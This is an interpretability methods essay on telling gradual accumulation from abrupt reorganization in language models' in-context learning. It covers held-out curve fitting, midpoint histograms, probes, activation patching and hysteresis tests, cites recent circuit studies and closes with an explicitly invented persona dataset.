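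Rounding can make a steady rise look like a series of steps. Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In the worked example for personas, one more example near the transition adds only about 0.19 nats, which is not much larger than that spacing.

### Competing curves on new prompts

A researcher can fit a smooth curve, a kinked curve and a stepped curve to the log-odds on some of the prompts, then check which best predicts the log-odds on the rest. If the change is gradual, the smooth curve should predict at least as well as the other two. The test uses separate prompts because kinked and stepped curves usually have more parameters, so they can fit noise in the prompts used for fitting.

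Each new prompt needs its own transition point. If every prompt jumps at a different length, a single curve fitted to all of them will be smooth, which is the averaging problem again. The researcher should therefore learn the shape of the curve from the first group, then keep that shape fixed and shift the curve sideways to fit each new prompt.

A harder version of the test predicts where the curve reaches zero from only its start. In the invented reversed-label model, the log-odds are −4.6 after 2 examples and −3.0 after 10, and a straight line through these points reaches zero at 25. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 nats, the prediction is accurate to within about 3.5 examples. A jump at 15 would clearly contradict it. A curve whose rise slows would also contradict it, so the researcher first has to learn the rate of slowing from other prompts.

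### The spread at the midpoint

At the length where the average log-odds reach zero, a histogram of log-odds across prompts should show one cluster if every prompt's log-odds change gradually, and two if each prompt's log-odds jump at their own length.

The mix of questions can also produce two clusters. "Yes" was the in-character answer for only half of the persona statements, so a long prompt that made the model favor "Yes" by 3 nats would put half of the log-odds for the in-character answer near +3 and half near −3, even if the model had not adopted the persona. Separate histograms for statements where "Yes" is in character and statements where "No" is would show this.

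Questions also differ in how far context can move the model's answer. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) analyzes what happens when a prompt repeats an asserted answer without limit. On some questions the model's prediction never flips, while on others a flip becomes inevitable. Results pooled across both kinds of question would form two clusters even if every flip were gradual. To rule this out, researchers can test the same prompts at successive lengths and check whether results move from one cluster to the other in a single step or pass through intermediate values.

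A single cluster doesn't rule out jumps either. Two equally large bell curves merge into one hump unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. If prompts differ by fixed offsets with a standard deviation of 2.8 nats, as in an earlier example, a jump smaller than 5.6 nats wouldn't produce two separate clusters in the histogram.

### The width of the transition

Physicists look for a transition that sharpens as the system grows. Plain accumulation of evidence can imitate this. In the persona formula with α = 0.5, the width of the rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the transition point, is

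width / N* = 8.8 / |b|

where b is the prior log-odds. With priors of −6, −12 and −24, the transition points are 16, 64 and 256 examples, and the relative widths are 1.5, 0.73 and 0.37. The relative width halves whenever the transition point quadruples, which is the same 1/√n pattern as in the vote used to explain finite-size scaling. A researcher who saw this pattern might well announce a phase transition, but here it comes from a smooth formula applied to one prompt at a time.

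The number of nats that one more example adds at the transition point is more informative. Under the formula, this number falls as the prior gets stronger, whereas it would stay constant if every example counted equally. If the change is collective, with the parts of a task suddenly fitting together, the number should rise as the task grows. Steering can vary the prior without changing the prompts. Task size is harder to vary on its own, because a graph with more words also differs in how often each link appears.

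### Geometry against a null model

Neighbor mixing alone can produce a map of a graph in a model's activations, so researchers need a baseline that includes only mixing. They can build it by taking each word's vector from a prompt that lists the words in random order, adding a fixed share of the preceding word's vector at every step of the real walk, and averaging over the same window of tokens as for the model. The share is the only adjustable constant, and one long prompt is enough to set it. If the normalized energy of the real activations matches the baseline at every prompt length, mixing explains the geometry. If it drops below the baseline beyond a certain length, the model has started to do something besides mixing.

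*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a baseline computed from the model itself, which replaces a head's attention from one token to another with the average attention between tokens of those two types, either across a large body of text or within one prompt. The mean-field deviation, the difference between this average and the head's actual behavior, tends to be larger in prompts that require more in-context learning. It also detects a known reorganization during training. In three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average over the whole body of text did not change the loss early in training, but began to do so around the time induction heads appeared.

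On a graph walk, researchers could calculate this deviation at every context length and look for a sudden increase. Measuring it from an average taken within the walk could hide part of the change, because that average already includes some of what the induction heads do there. An average over ordinary text avoids this problem but leaves out simple mixing between words that rarely occur together.

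Another useful control is to compute the energy for a graph with the same words in shuffled positions. If that energy also falls, the drop has little to do with the structure of the walk.

### A fixed probe beside a refitted one

A fixed probe can stop detecting a concept if the concept's direction drifts, so a researcher should refit a second probe at each prompt length and test both on questions that neither has seen. If both probes' scores fall together, the two groups of answers are getting closer. If only the fixed probe fails, the direction has turned. The angles between successive refitted directions measure how fast it turned. They should be similar throughout if the drift was steady, but one should be much larger than the rest if there was a sudden reorganization.

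Noise alone can produce a large angle between two probe directions. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal, independent noise in each, and the two groups of answers are five standard deviations apart. A researcher estimates the direction as the difference between the group averages, using 100 answers per group. Two directions estimated this way from separate samples at the same length will be about 76 degrees apart on average, yet each will classify about 89% of new answers correctly. Real activations are less uniform, so the figure will differ. Researchers need to fit the probe twice at the same length, on separate samples, before they interpret an angle between two lengths.

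### Patching the same components at different lengths

If the mechanism changes, the components that matter should change too. Gradual accumulation predicts that the same attention heads drive the answer on both sides of the transition and that their effect grows. Reorganization predicts that some heads start to matter, stop mattering or change roles.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind. The prompts contained patterns of three arbitrary words, in which the third word repeated either the first or the second, and ended with an incomplete pattern. Earlier research had found a circuit of three groups of attention heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent words by their role in the pattern, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the word that fills it. When the third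 word repeated the first, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 99% by ten examples.

Wessel scored each head by transplanting its output between two matched prompts and measuring how much this changed the difference between two answers' logits. On one of the rules, the score of the leading symbolic induction head in Gemma grew about eightfold from one example to ten. Averaged over both rules, its score was 1.4 with one example, 2.7 with two, 5.8 with four and 9.0 with ten. The gain per example was 1.3 for the second, and averaged 1.5 over the next two and 0.5 over the last six. The same few heads scored highest throughout, and Wessel reports that no stage had a "discrete onset".

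These scores come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, which could make the circuit look better established at one example than it was. But the selection also helps to rule out an on-off switch. If the circuit were fully on in the prompts the model got right and off in the others, the heads would score about as high with one example as with ten. (Lucky guesses could lower the early scores, so this argument isn't watertight.)

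Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into prompts with one example or none.

| What Wessel copied into Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 17% |
| All available stages | 56% | 88% |
| Retrieval heads only | 18% | 67% |
| Symbolic induction heads only, from a prompt with different words | 23% | 54% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5% | 9% |

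(With no examples, the abstraction heads have nowhere to write, so "all available stages" means the other two.)

The 88% figure overstates how much of the circuit was already working, because the donor prompt ended with the same words and had the same answer, which retrieval heads may have copied across. Wessel argues that pure copying would have reached 99%, but also attributes the gap between 88% and 99% to heads that the method probably missed, so the gap doesn't show whether the heads copied the answer. The fourth row is better evidence because a donor with different words can supply only the rule, not the answer, and accuracy still rose from 17% to 54%. The result varies between models, though. With no examples and the same rule, it was 39% in Llama 3.1 8B but only 1% in Qwen 3 4B.

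Wessel also varied the strength of the signal by summing the outputs of the important heads into a single vector and adding it, at different sizes, to prompts with no examples. Accuracy was 2% at the vector's natural size, 22% at five times that size, 55% at ten times and 86% at 25 times. Accuracy rose with no visible threshold, but high accuracy required a vector far larger than normal. Removing the retrieval heads cut the 86% to 13%.

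Wessel's results favor amplification of an existing mechanism over the appearance of a new one. The main evidence against a sudden onset is the steady growth of the scores, though they were measured at only four context lengths. The patching results are weaker evidence because the model's weights are the same at every length, so later heads may respond to the right input whenever they receive it, even if that input arrives abruptly in ordinary prompts. Qwen also fits this explanation less well. Its leading symbolic induction head peaked at two examples and then lost half its effect while other heads gained, so some of the computation moved between heads.

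Several other studies have followed such components as examples accumulate:

- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied heads whose outputs translate into words for the task, such as "opposite" when the task is to give antonyms. With more examples, the number of these heads and the strength of their output both rose. But a head counted only if a task word was among the top ten words decoded from its output, so an apparently new head could be an old one that had crossed the cutoff.
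- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual examples, which explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. That fits gradual accumulation. When some examples were ambiguous, however, attention shifted toward the clear ones, so the contribution of an example depends on what else is in the prompt.
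- Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, mapped which positions in a prompt need to pass information to which others. For each of five tasks, they chose a small set of routes by its performance on short prompts, mainly with three examples. With ten examples it still preserved at least 90% of Gemma 2 2B's accuracy. Different heads could still be using the same routes at the two lengths.
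- *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the important heads in Llama 2 7B stayed consistent between four and ten examples. That range would miss most of the transition in Gemma, which was already 93% accurate with four.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence of a changing role. Its prompts paired cities with the capitals of their countries and never named the countries. In Gemma 2 27B, one pair of attention heads represents the country. The researchers copied this pair's output from a prompt about another country and checked how highly the model then ranked that country's capital. With 20 examples, the capital was in the top ten in at least 73% of cases. With two examples, it ranked around a thousandth in the weaker cases. Even with very few examples, though, the heads' outputs partly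 separated the countries. The model seems to represent the country before it makes much use of that representation, which is a change in how activations are used. The effect of copying the output grew gradually as the researchers added examples, so this change is evidence of reorganization but not of a jump.

### Reversing the evidence

Some systems switch states at one threshold as an input rises and at another as it falls, which physicists call hysteresis. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) explains how this works in a different setting, the routing of tokens between specialized parts of a model. Between the two thresholds, the system has two stable states, so it stays in its current state until that state disappears at one threshold, and it returns only at the other. For a prompt, the equivalent test is to add examples of a persona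 until the model adopts it, then add contrary examples until it stops.

A test for hysteresis is hard to interpret because the old examples remain in the context. In the worked persona example, the model switches at 16 examples. Suppose the prompt continues to 36 persona examples and then gives contrary ones. If the discount depends on the total number of examples, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, the model switches back at the 10th contrary example, when persona examples still outnumber contrary ones by 26. If each example instead keeps a weight set by its position, with later examples counting for less, the model switches back only at the 28th, when the lead has fallen to 8. The second case looks like hysteresis, even though neither formula has two stable states.

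In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type on small transformers they had trained themselves. Each prompt gave up to 20 examples of a linear function and then up to 20 of a quadratic one, or the reverse. Errors on the second function were larger when the prompt contained more examples of the first, and further examples of the second reduced the errors by less and less. The earlier examples clearly interfered, but a weighted sum of all the evidence would produce the same pattern.

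*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis as the area between the curves for the way down and the way back. The area was zero for an agent without memory and between 4 and 21 for agents that carried a separate mood variable. A transformer has no such variable, so deleting the old examples returns its output probabilities to what they were before.

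It is therefore better to compare the same examples in different orders. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this by moving one compelling piece of scientific evidence between four places in an otherwise identical list of ten and comparing the model's stated beliefs. Order can also matter without two stable states, since Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads tend to favor recent examples. But that preference should shift the log-odds for most mixtures of evidence, whereas with two stable states, order should have a large effect mainly when the evidence is nearly balanced.

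Real hysteresis is most likely in live conversations, because the model's own replies become part of the context. Each reply in character adds evidence for the persona. Replaying the same user messages with neutral scripted replies would show how much this feedback contributes.

### Tests and predictions

| Test | Gradual change with a nonlinear readout | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at every length | Similar or slowly shrinking steps | One much larger step, on any axis |
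| Curves on new prompts | Smooth curve predicts at least as well | Kinked or stepped curve predicts better |
| Spread at the midpoint | One cluster | Two clusters, with prompts jumping between them |
| Width of the transition | Nats per example at the midpoint stay level or fall | Nats per example rise with task size |
| Geometry against a null model | Matches neighbor mixing throughout | Departs from it beyond some length |
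| Fixed and refitted probes | Direction stays put or turns steadily | Direction turns much faster at one length |
| Patching and removal | Same heads, growing effect | Heads gain, lose or change roles |
| Reversed evidence | Order has a small, even effect | Order decides the answer when evidence is balanced |

These predictions apply to a sudden reorganization. A slow one could look like gradual change in the first four tests and still be detectable in the activations.

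### An invented dataset

Suppose a researcher measures the log-odds of an in-character answer on six prompts at seven lengths.

| Examples | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.1 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 3.1 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
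| 25 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | −2.9 | −3.2 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| 35 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The average rises by exactly 0.2 nats per example, which looks like gradual accumulation. On a logarithmic axis, the rise would seem to speed up, because going from 5 to 10 examples adds 1 nat and going from 10 to 20 adds 2. But the value for each individual prompt changes by at most 0.4 nats at every step except one, where it jumps by about 6. That jump appears on both linear and logarithmic axes.

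The researcher fits three curve shapes to prompts A, C and E and tests them on B, D and F, letting each curve shift sideways to suit each prompt. The root-mean-square error is 1.7 nats for a straight line that climbs by 0.2 nats per example, 1.5 nats for a kinked curve that is flat at −3 and then climbs, and 0.13 nats for a step from −3 to 3.

At the midpoint of 20 examples, the average log-odds are zero, but no single prompt is near zero. Three prompts have log-odds between 2.8 and 3.1, and three have log-odds between −3.0 and −2.8.

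All three tests suggest jumps within single prompts, while the average alone would have suggested the opposite. But the measurements are five examples apart, so a smooth rise of 6 nats over four or five examples would look the same as a jump. The researcher then measures prompt D at 21, 22, 23 and 24 examples and gets −3.1, −2.9, 2.8 and 3.0 nats. Almost the whole change comes with the 23rd example. If the jump stays at 23 when the examples are reordered, the next step is to patch the same heads at 22 and 23 examples.
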